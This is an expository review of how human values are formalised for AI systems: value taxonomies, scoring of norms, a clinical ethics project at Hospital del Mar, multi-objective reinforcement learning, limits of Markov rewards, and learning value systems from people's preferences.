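These conditions keep the parent's score between those of its least and most important children. Suppose the children score 0.2 and 0.8. If both scored 0.2, the parent would score 0.2, and raising one child to 0.8 cannot lower the parent's score, so the parent scores at least 0.2. The same reasoning, starting from two children at 0.8, shows that the parent scores at most 0.8. Any calculation that meets these conditions is an average in the broad sense, which includes the median and the minimum. Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice to whoever builds the system and use the ordinary mean in their examples.

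People rarely score every node, so an algorithm fills the gaps using the rule that a parent's score is the mean of its children's. If fairness has importance 0.4 and one of its two children has 0.7, the other must have 0.1, because (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4. If two children lack scores and nothing below them has one, the algorithm divides the remainder equally between them. If the scores contradict each other, the algorithm reports an error and stops.

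The arithmetic can produce scores that are unsupported or out of range. If the known child scored 0.9 instead of 0.7, the other would get −0.1, and the taxonomy would record opposition to an idea that nobody had mentioned. If fairness scored 0.9 and the known child 0.7, the other would get 1.1, which is off the scale, and the published algorithm does not check for this. The inferred scores are therefore best treated as guesses to check with people. Another option is to learn the scores from people's choices, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts.

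### Scoring behaviour

To score what a person, a community or an AI system does, the model uses only the property nodes. It multiplies each property's importance by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies the property, then divides the total by the number of properties:

score = (I(p₁) × s(p₁) + I(p₂) × s(p₂) + …) / number of properties

Suppose a community gives p₁ importance 1 and p₃ importance 0.5, and ignores p₂. It divides tasks very evenly, so s(p₃) = 0.9, but its incentives for volunteering are only moderately effective, so s(p₁) = 0.5. The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

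Because the formula divides by the number of properties, perfect behaviour in this community would score only 0.75. Adding a minor property can also lower the score. If the community adopted a third property with importance 0.1 and satisfied it completely, its score would fall from 0.475 to 0.35, although its behaviour had not got worse. Dividing by the total importance instead would avoid this, and the score would rise from 0.63 to 0.66. Osman and d'Inverno offer their formula as one simple choice among many, so the flaw is easy to repair, but it matters if the score is used as a training signal or as a threshold for blocking an action.

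The score does not use the labels. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine may need only the properties, but they keep the labels because people need them to discuss what a value means and to see where a new interpretation belongs. The community that supports older people could add its own branch to the existing diagram instead of starting again.

### Contexts and groups

A *context-based* taxonomy has the same nodes and links as the general one but its own importance scores. To drop a property in a context, people set its importance to 0. The community that supports older people gives p₁ and p₂ a score of 0 and p₃ a score of 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno then have the single parents see the new branch, like it, and revise their scores to 0.8 for p₁, 0 for p₂ and 0.7 for p₃.

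Osman and d'Inverno say that the labels above p₃ inherit its 0.9 in the older people's community. This holds only if branches with a score of 0 are left out of the average. If reciprocity is included with its score of 0, fairness gets (0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.45, and a community that cares a great deal about one kind of fairness appears to care only moderately about fairness overall.

Osman and d'Inverno keep a value's general label stable but let all the content beneath it change with context. This departs from Schwartz, for whom values hold across situations.

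Every taxonomy also belongs to a person or a group. The notation can represent one party's beliefs about another's taxonomy, so an assistant could store its user's taxonomy and its own guess at the taxonomy of the user's colleague. Who chooses a group's taxonomy depends on the context. A company might choose it for a care robot, an elected board might choose it for a hospital, and members might vote on it in an app like uHelp. Osman and d'Inverno point to existing methods for combining individual scores but leave open how a group that disagrees about what a value means should settle on one diagram.

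### Scoring a norm by what it changes

The taxonomy is used to score behaviour, but the people who run a hospital or an AI system mostly write rules. Carles Sierra, Osman and other colleagues proposed scoring a rule, or norm, by how it changes the states people end up in, and Nieves Montes and Sierra later searched for norms that score as high as possible. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) presents a general version of the idea.

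One approach is to describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes these transitions. Without income tax, someone with 500 euros who receives a salary of 1,000 ends up with 1,500. Under a norm that taxes income at 20 per cent, they end up with 1,300. For each value, a number between −1 and 1 measures how much better or worse one state is than another. A norm's score for that value is the average of these numbers over all the steps in all the sequences of states that the norm allows.

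Barez and Torr use the example of a self-driving car and the value of safety. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays in a safe state, nothing changes, and the norm scores 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the car may move to an unsafe state, a change of −0.2, and then to an accident, a further change of −0.4. The changes on that trip average −0.3. Suppose there is only one other trip, in which the car speeds up and then returns to safety, for changes of −0.2 and +0.2. That trip averages 0, so the norm scores (−0.3 + 0) / 2 = −0.15, which is lower than the score for slow driving. Barez and Torr report −0.22 for the fast norm, based on four trips that they do not list.

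The example shows some problems with the method. A trip that passes through danger and back scores 0, the same as a trip that was never dangerous, because the later gain cancels the loss. A norm that kept the car parked would also score 0 on safety, so safety has to be scored alongside efficiency. The method also treats all trips as equally likely. If the crash happened on one trip in a thousand, weighting the trips by probability would change the fast norm's score from −0.15 to −0.0003. Barez and Torr say they made this assumption for simplicity and later versions could use real probabilities. They also note that listing every path becomes unmanageable in a large system, since ten actions at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ paths.

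### Doctors in Barcelona

Osman's institute has spent several years trying to apply these ideas at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. Medical ethics is a natural test because the profession already agrees on four values: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice.

*Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) focuses on one of a hospital's more than 1,600 protocols, a scale of treatment intensity that runs from no limits on treatment (level 1) to only comfort at the end of life (level 5). An AI tool would check a proposed treatment against the scale and tell the doctor which values the treatment promotes or damages. The data for such a tool did not exist in digital form, so the doctors began collecting cases. They added three values to the standard four: cost efficiency for the hospital, and pain control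 and quality of life for the patient.

In one case, a 73-year-old with several chronic illnesses and less than six months to live had entered at level 4, which allows mainly symptom control. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen for comfort, although the record describes the procedure as not useful. The doctors who analysed the case judged that it promoted autonomy, beneficence, pain control and quality of life, but undermined non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency. They also concluded that the patient should have been at level 3.

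Three doctors at the hospital had separately ranked the four standard values, with justice first, then non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. If these ranks become weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the catheter scores 2 + 1 − 4 − 3 = −4, a clear recommendation against it. The treating doctor used it anyway. The added values may explain the decision, or the ranking may not hold for a dying patient. The model can represent either explanation, by adding values or changing the scores in that context, but the general ranking would not have predicted the decision. The added values also overlap with beneficence, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge, so the same relief from pain could count three times.

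In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024) held long discussions with three doctors over several months in 2023 and 2024 to define four values. They split the values into two kinds. Beneficence and non-maleficence depend on consequences, so their formulas compare the patient's condition before and after treatment. The doctors helped identify 13 general variables, including frailty, discomfort and the ability to manage daily activities. The simplest formula adds up the changes in these variables, counting a decrease as positive because lower numbers are better. If discomfort falls from 3 to 1 while frailty rises from 2 to 3, the result is 2 − 1 = +1. The discussions did not settle which variables matter for which value or how much each should count.

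Autonomy depends on duties, which a doctor can break even when the patient does well. The doctors expressed autonomy as norms: inform the patient about the effects of accepting or refusing treatment unless the patient prefers not to know, respect the patient's wishes, and do not pressure the patient. Each norm gets a score of 1 or 0, and the weighted sum of these scores is the score for autonomy.

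The team could not define justice, the value that the three doctors had ranked first. Whether a treatment is just depends on how other patients fare, so facts about one patient alone cannot settle it. Justice also has several meanings. In the tests reported in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 language models favoured justice over the other three values. When they chose justice, they most often divided resources equally, and less often based the choice on need or equity. A hospital that instructed one of these models to put justice first might get equal division when it wanted priority for the sickest.

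Because the discussions took so long and included only three doctors, the team designed a larger study. Ten doctors and nurses would assess 150 synthetic cases, based on real ones and chosen because the values conflict in them. In the first stage, each participant would predict how 15 patients will change after a given action. In the second, each would judge 45 other cases, without seeing the diagnosis, on whether the action promoted, damaged or did not affect each value. A search program would then look for the arithmetic formula that best fits the answers, with a penalty for every extra operation to favour short formulas, which doctors can read and dispute more easily.

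*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman et al., 2025) sketches an algorithm that would use such judgements to write protocols. It scores each action separately on each value, then discards an action if another scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. The user chooses one of the remaining actions, and the protocol makes it obligatory for patients in the same condition.

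Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues go too far in saying that the resulting protocol is aligned with all four values by construction. Suppose one treatment scores 0.9 for beneficence and −0.8 for autonomy, and another scores 0.2 and 0.1. Neither is better on both values, so the algorithm keeps both, and the user could make the first obligatory even though it seriously violates autonomy. The algorithm usefully removes treatments that sacrifice one value for no gain in another, but it leaves the hard trade-off to whoever picks from the list. It also needs labelled cases for justice, and the team has not yet established which facts about a case should determine those labels.

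### Who writes the properties?

In Osman and d'Inverno's scheme, the people affected discuss the abstract ideas, and engineers turn them into properties. Much of the moral content enters at that second stage. For example, property p₃ requires the difference between the actual division of tasks and an equal division to stay below a threshold. Suppose four volunteers do 5, 3, 3 and 1 of twelve tasks. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Osman and d'Inverno suggest as one option, the difference is about 0.12, so the community counts as fair if the threshold is 0.2 but not if it is 0.1. The volunteer who did five tasks would probably have a view on where to set the threshold, but may never learn that someone chose it.

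Thresholds like this already affect patients. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, studied an app that warns people with a chronic lung disease of a coming flare-up and may advise them to contact a doctor. If the app gives that advice too readily, it adds to the pressure on health services, and if it waits too long, patients suffer. They find that existing methods for turning values into design requirements give little practical guidance on getting the necessary information from the people affected. They propose workshops built around fictional scenarios based on discussions with health workers and two patients. They tried the first workshop on three people from their own institute, so it is too early to tell whether patients would produce usable thresholds.

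Engineers can also get a property backwards. The property p₁ is meant to stop members from asking for more help than they offer, but Osman and d'Inverno write it as requests / offers > 1, and satisfaction rises with the ratio. A member who asks ten times and offers twice has a ratio of 5. If the largest possible ratio is 10, this member gets a satisfaction of (5 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 0.44. A member who asks twice and offers ten times gets −0.8. The formula therefore rewards the members whom the single parents wanted to restrain, and it remains in a February 2026 version of the paper. Barez and Torr make a similar mistake when they define a positive number as a preference for the earlier state, which would give a car credit for leaving a safe state, and then use the opposite sign in their example.

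Both errors are easy to correct and do not affect the underlying ideas. They show an advantage of writing values formally, since a reader can find the mistake in a one-line formula and fix it by inverting the ratio. Nobody could do that with a faulty preference in a reward model. But specialists missed these errors in their own short papers, and a hospital's taxonomy might contain hundreds of such formulas.

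### What a checkable property leaves out

A correct property can still miss most of what people mean by a value. Property p₃ counts tasks, so an evening spent with someone who is ill counts the same as lending a few chairs, and volunteers who all did equally little would satisfy it perfectly. Property p₁ counts offers of help, which protects members whom the app never chooses but also lets someone earn credit by offering only when nobody needs help.

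Osman and d'Inverno partly address this. They allow a property to be as complex as the formal language permits and to apply to an action itself as well as to its results, so a taxonomy could include a ban on lying whatever the consequences. Engineers could also weight tasks by hours or effort. But each refinement needs more data and makes the taxonomy harder to read, and some ideas have no obvious data to measure them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rely on the medical team to report whether a doctor has pressured a patient, rather than trying to detect it by computer, so the people whose conduct is in question supply the score.

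The scoring formula uses only properties, so ideas without a property have no effect on the score. "Fitting reward" in the uHelp diagram has none, so it would add nothing even if a community gave it the highest importance. The model therefore favours whatever is easiest to count, and a reader who looks only at the labels could miss this. One safeguard would be to report, next to each score, which important labels have no properties beneath them.

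### Little evidence from behaviour

The uHelp taxonomy is based on real discussions with users, but the satisfaction figures in the worked example are illustrative, and Osman and d'Inverno do not test whether the app treats people more fairly when it uses the model. Barez and Torr state that their method has not been validated empirically. The hospital project has published its variables, study design and algorithm, but no results from the study or from applying the algorithm to the hospital's protocols. The website of VALAWAI, the EU-funded project behind the work, describes the tool for doctors as something the team envisions.

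The planned study would collect three ratings for each of its 150 cases, enough to show how often doctors and nurses agree that a treatment promotes a value. Where they disagree, no single formula can match them all. A harder test would compare the formulas' results with other clinicians' judgments on cases not used to fit the formulas. Even a good match would not show whether the scores improve doctors' decisions, or whether an AI system trained on them would behave well.

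## Can values be turned into rewards without losing anything?

Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy can score behaviour separately on each value, but reinforcement learning trains a policy on one number per action, so the scores have to be converted into rewards and combined. The conversion is fairly easy, but combining the rewards can rule out the compromises people want most.

### From a written value to a reward vector

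Before the hospital project, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defined a moral value as a set of norms plus a function that rates actions from −1 to 1. Its rule for turning a value into rewards subtracts 1 point for each norm an action breaks and adds the action's rating if it is positive. Bad actions that no norm forbids earn 0, because the researchers did not want to restrict the system further. For civility, throwing rubbish at someone earns −1, putting it in a bin earns 1, and tossing it aside harmlessly earns 0.

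A system that serves several values receives one reward for each, and the list of them is a *reward vector*, r = (r₁, r₂, …). Each policy then has a vector of expected totals. The usual way to get a single number is *linear scalarisation*, which multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results:

R = w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Any standard training method can then maximise R. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers add ethics as an extra reward alongside goals such as profit, while others add only a penalty for bad conduct. It advises researchers to treat these techniques as established and focus on how to represent ethics within them.

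### The compromise that no weights select

Suppose the café assistant can follow one of three policies, each scored on honesty and kindness. The blunt policy harshly criticizes the budget and scores (10, 0). The gentle policy hints that some costs seem to be missing and scores (4, 4). The flattering policy scores (0, 10). The operator wants at least 3 on both values, which only the gentle policy achieves.

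| Weights (honesty, kindness) | Blunt | Gentle | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

When the weights add up to 1, the gentle policy always totals 4, while at least one extreme policy totals 5 or more because one of the weights must be at least 0.5. No positive weights select the gentle policy, and a small change in the weights around 0.5 flips the assistant from one extreme to the other. If the gentle policy scored (6, 6), equal weights would select it. On a graph, (6, 6) lies beyond the straight line joining the two extremes, and (4, 4) falls short of it. Specialists use the term *convex hull* for the set of policies that at least one choice of weights would select.

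An assistant that tossed a coin before each conversation to choose between bluntness and flattery would average (5, 5), which beats the gentle policy on both values. But half the users would get a humiliating reply and the other half would never hear about the rent, so every conversation would fail one of the values. A developer who looked only at averages would not see that the weights had lost any guarantee about individual conversations.

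Let u be 1 if both scores are at least 3, and 0 otherwise. The difference comes from whether we average before or after applying u. Averaging the coin-tosser's scores first gives u(5, 5) = 1, while applying u to each conversation and then averaging gives 0. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order, so no choice of weights can express a requirement about individual cases.

### Priorities, thresholds and constraints

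One alternative is strict priority, or lexicographic order, which ranks policies by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. If honesty comes first, the assistant is blunt, and a policy scoring 10 on honesty and 0 on the next value would beat one scoring 9.99 and 10. Measured scores rarely tie exactly, so the lower value may almost never count. Priority works better when the top value has a ceiling that many policies reach, such as zero broken norms.

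A threshold selects the gentle policy, but somebody has to choose the threshold, as in the uHelp example. A policy scoring 2.9 then fails while a nearly identical one scoring 3 passes. Maximising the lower of the two scores also selects the gentle policy, but this assumes that a 4 for honesty is equivalent to a 4 for kindness.

Constrained training maximises one value while keeping the average of another above a limit. It usually enforces the limit with a penalty whose weight rises while the system breaks the limit and falls while it complies, so nobody has to guess the weight. But the limit applies only to the average. If an assistant is trained to maximise honesty while keeping average kindness at 3 or more, the best policy is to be blunt in 70 per cent of conversations and flattering in the rest. Average honesty is then 7 and average kindness is 3, which satisfies the constraint even though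 70 per cent of users get no kindness.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers food and materials. In one test, killing a harmless animal was a violation, and the agent could farm instead. An agent trained only on the game's points killed a harmless animal in 95 per cent of games.

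Their threshold objective scored each whole game:

u = gate × points − number of killings

The gate is close to 1 for up to one killing and close to 0 from the second. For an agent with 30 points, the first killing costs about 1 point and the second about 31. Because the price of a killing depends on what has already happened, the agent also received its running totals as an input. The researchers compared this agent with one trained under a constraint and one trained with a fixed weight, over about 2,400 games each:

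| Training objective | Average points | Games with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Constraint on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The figures for the fixed weight exaggerate its disadvantage, because that agent also killed nearly twice as often on average. The comparison with the constrained agent is fairer and shows a small gap. The gap was much larger in a test that limited wood harvesting, where the threshold agent exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 10 per cent of games and the constrained agent did so in 55 per cent. However, each result rests on only three training runs, and one run in the wood test collapsed.

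The guarantee for each game did not lower the score any further, since the threshold and constrained agents both scored about 3 points below the unrestricted agent's 37. Every method lost about 16 per cent of the points when it avoided killing almost entirely.

Singh and colleagues also trained a small network on pairwise comparisons to imitate a strict version of their rule. In a third test, the examples never contained more than one violation per game, and the network rated some games with three violations above games with one, which the written formula cannot do.

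### Making the weight large enough

Under some conditions, an ordinary weighted sum can reproduce strict priority. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, call their method *ethical embedding*. It trains the system on

R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

where R₀ rewards the system's own task, R_N penalises broken norms and R_E rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy does better on either norms or praiseworthy acts. The researchers prove that, with a large enough w, every optimal policy is ethical and also does the task as well as any ethical policy can.

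The proof starts from any policy that is not ethical. Its ethical score is lower than an ethical policy's, so with a large enough weight w, the shortfall outweighs whatever the policy gains on the task. If the environment has finitely many situations and actions, there are only finitely many fixed policies to rule out, and the largest weight needed for any of them works for all.

The proof also requires that at least one ethical policy exists. No such policy exists if, for example, the only way to rescue someone is to break a norm, because then no policy is best at both following norms and rescuing people. The method therefore gives no guarantee in such dilemmas, where people most want guidance.

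The test environment is the Public Civility Game, in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent gets 20 points at its destination and loses 1 at every other step. It loses 10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and gains 10 for putting it in a bin. With discounting, the expected totals are:

| Policy | Task | Norms | Praiseworthy acts | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
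| Throw it aside harmlessly | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At w = 0.7, the last two policies tie, because 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27. With a weight just above 0.7, the agent learned to use the bin.

This is consistent with the café example. Ethical embedding looks for the policy that does best on ethics, which is an extreme, whereas the gentle reply is a compromise between two values. Raising the weight on honesty would lead to the blunt reply.

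The weight w can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. In the 2022 paper, the ethical rewards are 1 instead of 10, so w has to exceed 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the weight as 7.1 in one place and 0.71 in another, apparently mixing the two scales. With the smaller rewards, a weight of 0.71 would make throwing rubbish at the other agent the optimal policy.

The weight also depends on which situations the guarantee covers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the method to an agent that should rescue people and avoid pushing them. The required weight was 0.53 when the agent always started in the same situation, but 3.56 when the guarantee had to hold from every starting situation. A developer who tested only the usual starting point could choose a weight that fails elsewhere.

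*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to ranked lists of values. It proves that, in a finite environment, the rewards can always be weighted so that the best policy under strict priority is also optimal for their sum. In its example, a self-driving car puts safety first, then comfort, then reaching its destination. The trained car stopped hitting pedestrians and bumps, and its score for reaching the destination fell from 10 to 6.

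The weights were 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for reaching the destination, the reverse of the ranking. The algorithm looks for the smallest weights that produce the right behaviour, and a small weight on a heavy penalty can be enough. Anyone who read the weights as the car's priorities would get the order backwards, so a readable model should keep the ranking alongside the weights. The example also doesn't require a choice between safety and comfort, because one policy is perfect on both. The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), reports that the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values.

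Finding the weights takes a lot of computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of values. In artificial environments, the 2023 algorithm took nearly five hours to handle seven values and about 820,000 situations. Almost every environment with more than seven values exceeded the ten-hour limit, and Schwartz's best-known list has ten. A language model can have far too many possible conversations to enumerate, so its developers could not calculate a weight this way.

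### What a single reward cannot express

Ethical embedding's guarantee covers only the optimal policy, and training rarely finds that policy in a complex environment. Suppose training in the civility game with w = 0.71 has produced two imperfect agents. One throws the rubbish aside nine times in ten and at another agent once in ten, so it averages 2.51 on the task and −1 on norms, for a total reward of 1.80. The other is slow but never hits anyone, and scores 1 on the task and 0 on norms, for a total of 1. The slow agent is better under strict priority for norms, but the agent that sometimes hits others gets the higher reward.

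A larger weight would fix this pair, but the question is whether any single reward can rank all policies correctly. Many researchers have assumed that a reward can express any goal, an idea known as the *reward hypothesis*. Most theorems that test it concern *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of possible courses of events. For each, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. Suppose an agent can run or skip a safety check at each of two points, and its designer considers every policy equally good except skipping both checks, which is unacceptable. Skipping only the first check must then leave the total reward unchanged,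 and so must skipping only the second. Because a Markov reward at the second point does not depend on what happened at the first, skipping both also leaves the total unchanged, so the reward cannot mark that policy as worse.

If the designer settles for ranking the three acceptable policies above the bad one, a small penalty for every skipped check is enough. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment and, if so, construct it.

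Skalse and Abate (2022), in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, made a broader claim about whole classes of tasks. The published version, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), treats a task as a ranking of all policies, and proves three results:

- **Several values.** A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking is a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict priority, maximising the worst score, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one value once another reaches a set level.
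- **Caution.** Someone may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A designer cannot build in this caution by replacing the reward with another that ranks every course of events the same way, because any such replacement only rescales the original total. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is nearly always true in practice.
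- **Possibility.** "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what an agent could do, even if it never does it. In one known environment, a designer could list every situation with no way back and penalise it. No single reward expresses the instruction in all environments.

The first result is compatible with ethical embedding because it concerns the ranking of all policies, while ethical embedding concerns only the best one. Skalse and Abate point out that for any fixed policy, some reward makes it optimal, so strict priority can govern the best policy even though no Markov reward ranks all the others correctly. They argue that the full ranking matters more, since training usually stops at an imperfect policy. In the civility game, every weight puts some pair of policies in the wrong order.

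*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which goals can be expressed as maximising a reward, rather than accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that all of them can. Roughly, preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and one more about how rewards add up over time. Someone who cannot rank political freedom against material security fails the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that any two options can be compared. Such cases are part of the argument over whether values can be formalised at all.

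The 2022 preprint of the paper also re-examines a counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which two policies differ only in a situation that neither reaches. No reward can favour one over the other, because they act identically in every situation they do reach. This is harmless if only what a system actually does matters, but an operator might well care what it would do in an emergency that has not yet happened.

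A designer can also ease the limits on Markov rewards by making the past part of the current state. This is why the threshold agent in Craftax received its running totals. Its reward at each step was the change in u, and without discounting these changes add up exactly to the value of u for the whole game. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Singh and colleagues used, the distortion reached 3 to 4 points, about as much as the loss from the one-killing budget.

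Other methods train directly on a formula that is not a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy to increase any smooth function of its separate scores. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) proves approximation guarantees for objectives that apply such a function to each case before averaging.

Vamplew (2022) argues that designers should keep rewards as vectors even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, because training a powerful system on one number makes harmful outcomes much more likely. A vector with a separate score for each value is also less opaque than an ordinary reward model's single score, because a reader can see which value a reply failed. Designers still have to decide how to trade the scores off, and Tzeng and Dignum (2025) say in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*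 that researchers have no agreed way to do that when values conflict.

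## How can a model of values be learned from people's choices?

In the studies above, researchers mostly wrote the rewards and weights themselves, and any mistakes they made went into the system. The alternative is to learn these numbers from people's choices. This requires learning a grounding for each value and, separately, a value system, which is how much each value counts for a particular person.

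*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with a driver choosing between two routes. The scores are costs, so those closer to zero are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

These scores are the grounding. If a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway totals −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though the city route scores better on efficiency, which matters more to them. A driver who gives efficiency four times the weight of sustainability would take the city route. Someone who saw only the two choices could not tell whether the drivers differed in their weights or in what they took efficiency to mean.

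### Watching people and asking them to compare

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. A typical program starts with guessed weights for the reward, computes the policy they would produce, and counts how often that policy takes each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights until the counts match the person's.

People's choices reveal little about how they rank the options they reject. If someone always picks action a over b and c, any reward function that puts a first fits the data, even if it ranks b and c in the wrong order. This matters in training because a system has to learn which of its poor attempts are better than others.

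*Preference-based learning* uses comparisons, as reward models do, but people compare whole courses of behaviour, including poor ones. The program adds up the rewards for every step of each course, giving totals S(A) and S(B), and puts them into the reward-model formula, written here another way:

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^S(A) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B))

Unlike an ordinary reward model, the program can learn from answers to a separate question about each value. It predicts that people will call the city route more efficient in 57 per cent of answers and the motorway more sustainable in 69 per cent. It also predicts a 55 per cent probability that the driver with weights of 2 and 1 will say they prefer the motorway overall.

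Values are easier to learn from choices when we know how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* proves that if people report exact strengths of preference, and a chain of comparisons links all the options, the learned total rewards match the true ones except for a constant. If the reward is also a weighted sum of a few measurable features, it is enough to have one more well-chosen example than there are features, so a road network with three features would need four routes. In practice nobody knows in advance which four to choose, and the paper used 7,000 comparisons for each value.

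### One grounding and several groups

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend this approach from one person to a society in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their model therefore has one reward vector for everybody and a separate set of weights, which are positive and add up to 1, for each group of like-minded people.

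Three measures describe how good such a model is. Each one counts the pairs of behaviours that two rankings put in a different order.

- **Coherence** is the average share of pairs on which the learned grounding of a value agrees with people's own judgements about that value.
- **Representativeness** is the average share of pairs on which a group's weights correctly predict its members' overall preferences. If the model predicts 9 of one person's 10 choices and 7 of another's, representativeness is 0.8.
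- **Conciseness** is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. A low figure suggests that the model has split people into groups that hardly differ.

The program looks for groups that make (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness) as small as possible, while giving priority to coherence. It works as follows:

1. Each person answers 100 comparisons for each value and 100 about their overall preference. The program fits a first model to these answers, and continues until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85.
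2. A software agent acts in the environment, using the weights of a group picked at random, and the program records what it does.
3. At regular intervals, the program shows some of the people new pairs taken from these records. They compare each pair on every value and then overall.
4. The program moves each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall answers, and merges groups whose weights are almost the same.
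5. It adjusts the groups' weights and the neural networks that produce one reward per value, so that both fit the answers better. If coherence on a value falls below the best level reached so far, the penalty for errors on that value rises.
6. It trains a policy network that takes a set of weights as an input. With one group's weights as the input, the network gives that group's policy. The program then returns to step 2.

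Step 3 includes new questions because a model can fit the first answers and still be wrong about behaviour that a trained policy discovers later.

### Firefighters and cars

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program in two small artificial environments, using only simulated people whose answers they calculated from fixed rewards and weights.

In the first environment, a firefighter must rescue people and put out a fire in a building. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. Stopping to check the state of the building scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. The researchers simulated 15 people, three with each of five sets of weights. The second environment is the self-driving car that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used, with achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort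 as its values. For this one, the researchers used 14 sets of weights and simulated 28 people.

The researchers compared their program with a version that learned only from the first batch of answers, and with an earlier preference-based method. The earlier method learns one reward per value but does not form groups, so they added a step that assigned each person one of a set of evenly spaced weights. The table's last column gives the largest gap, over all possible weights, between the best known policy and the best of the groups' policies. The gap's scale differs between the two environments.

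| Environment and method | Representativeness | Coherence on the worst value | Conciseness | Largest policy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, first answers only | 0.915 | 0.858 | 0.163 | 46.7 |
| Firefighter, earlier method | 0.922 | 0.863 | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Firefighter, new method | 0.968 | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| Car, first answers only | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.051 | 18.6 |
| Car, earlier method | 0.890 | 0.649 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
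| Car, new method | 0.908 | 0.748 | 0.044 | 1.52 |

The new method did best on representativeness in both environments. Its lead is clear in the firefighter test, but in the car test it is 0.018, only a little more than the typical variation between the ten runs (0.013).

A learned model of values can predict choices well and still fail as a critic, so testing its predictions is not enough. In the firefighter task, the model learned from the first answers alone predicted 91.5 per cent of overall preferences correctly, almost as many as the earlier method. But the policies trained on it were useless, with a gap of 46.7 in a task of at most 50 steps whose rewards run from −1 to 1.

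The new method had a different weakness in the car test. It predicted 91 per cent of overall preferences, but its grounding of comfort disagreed with the simulated people's on a quarter of the pairs. The researchers had given all 28 people the same grounding, so differences of opinion between them could not explain the mismatch. An operator who read "comfort" in this model would often be misled about what the model was rewarding.

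The program found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but these groups also need to be interpreted carefully. The two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5 per cent of pairs, and in some runs two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy.

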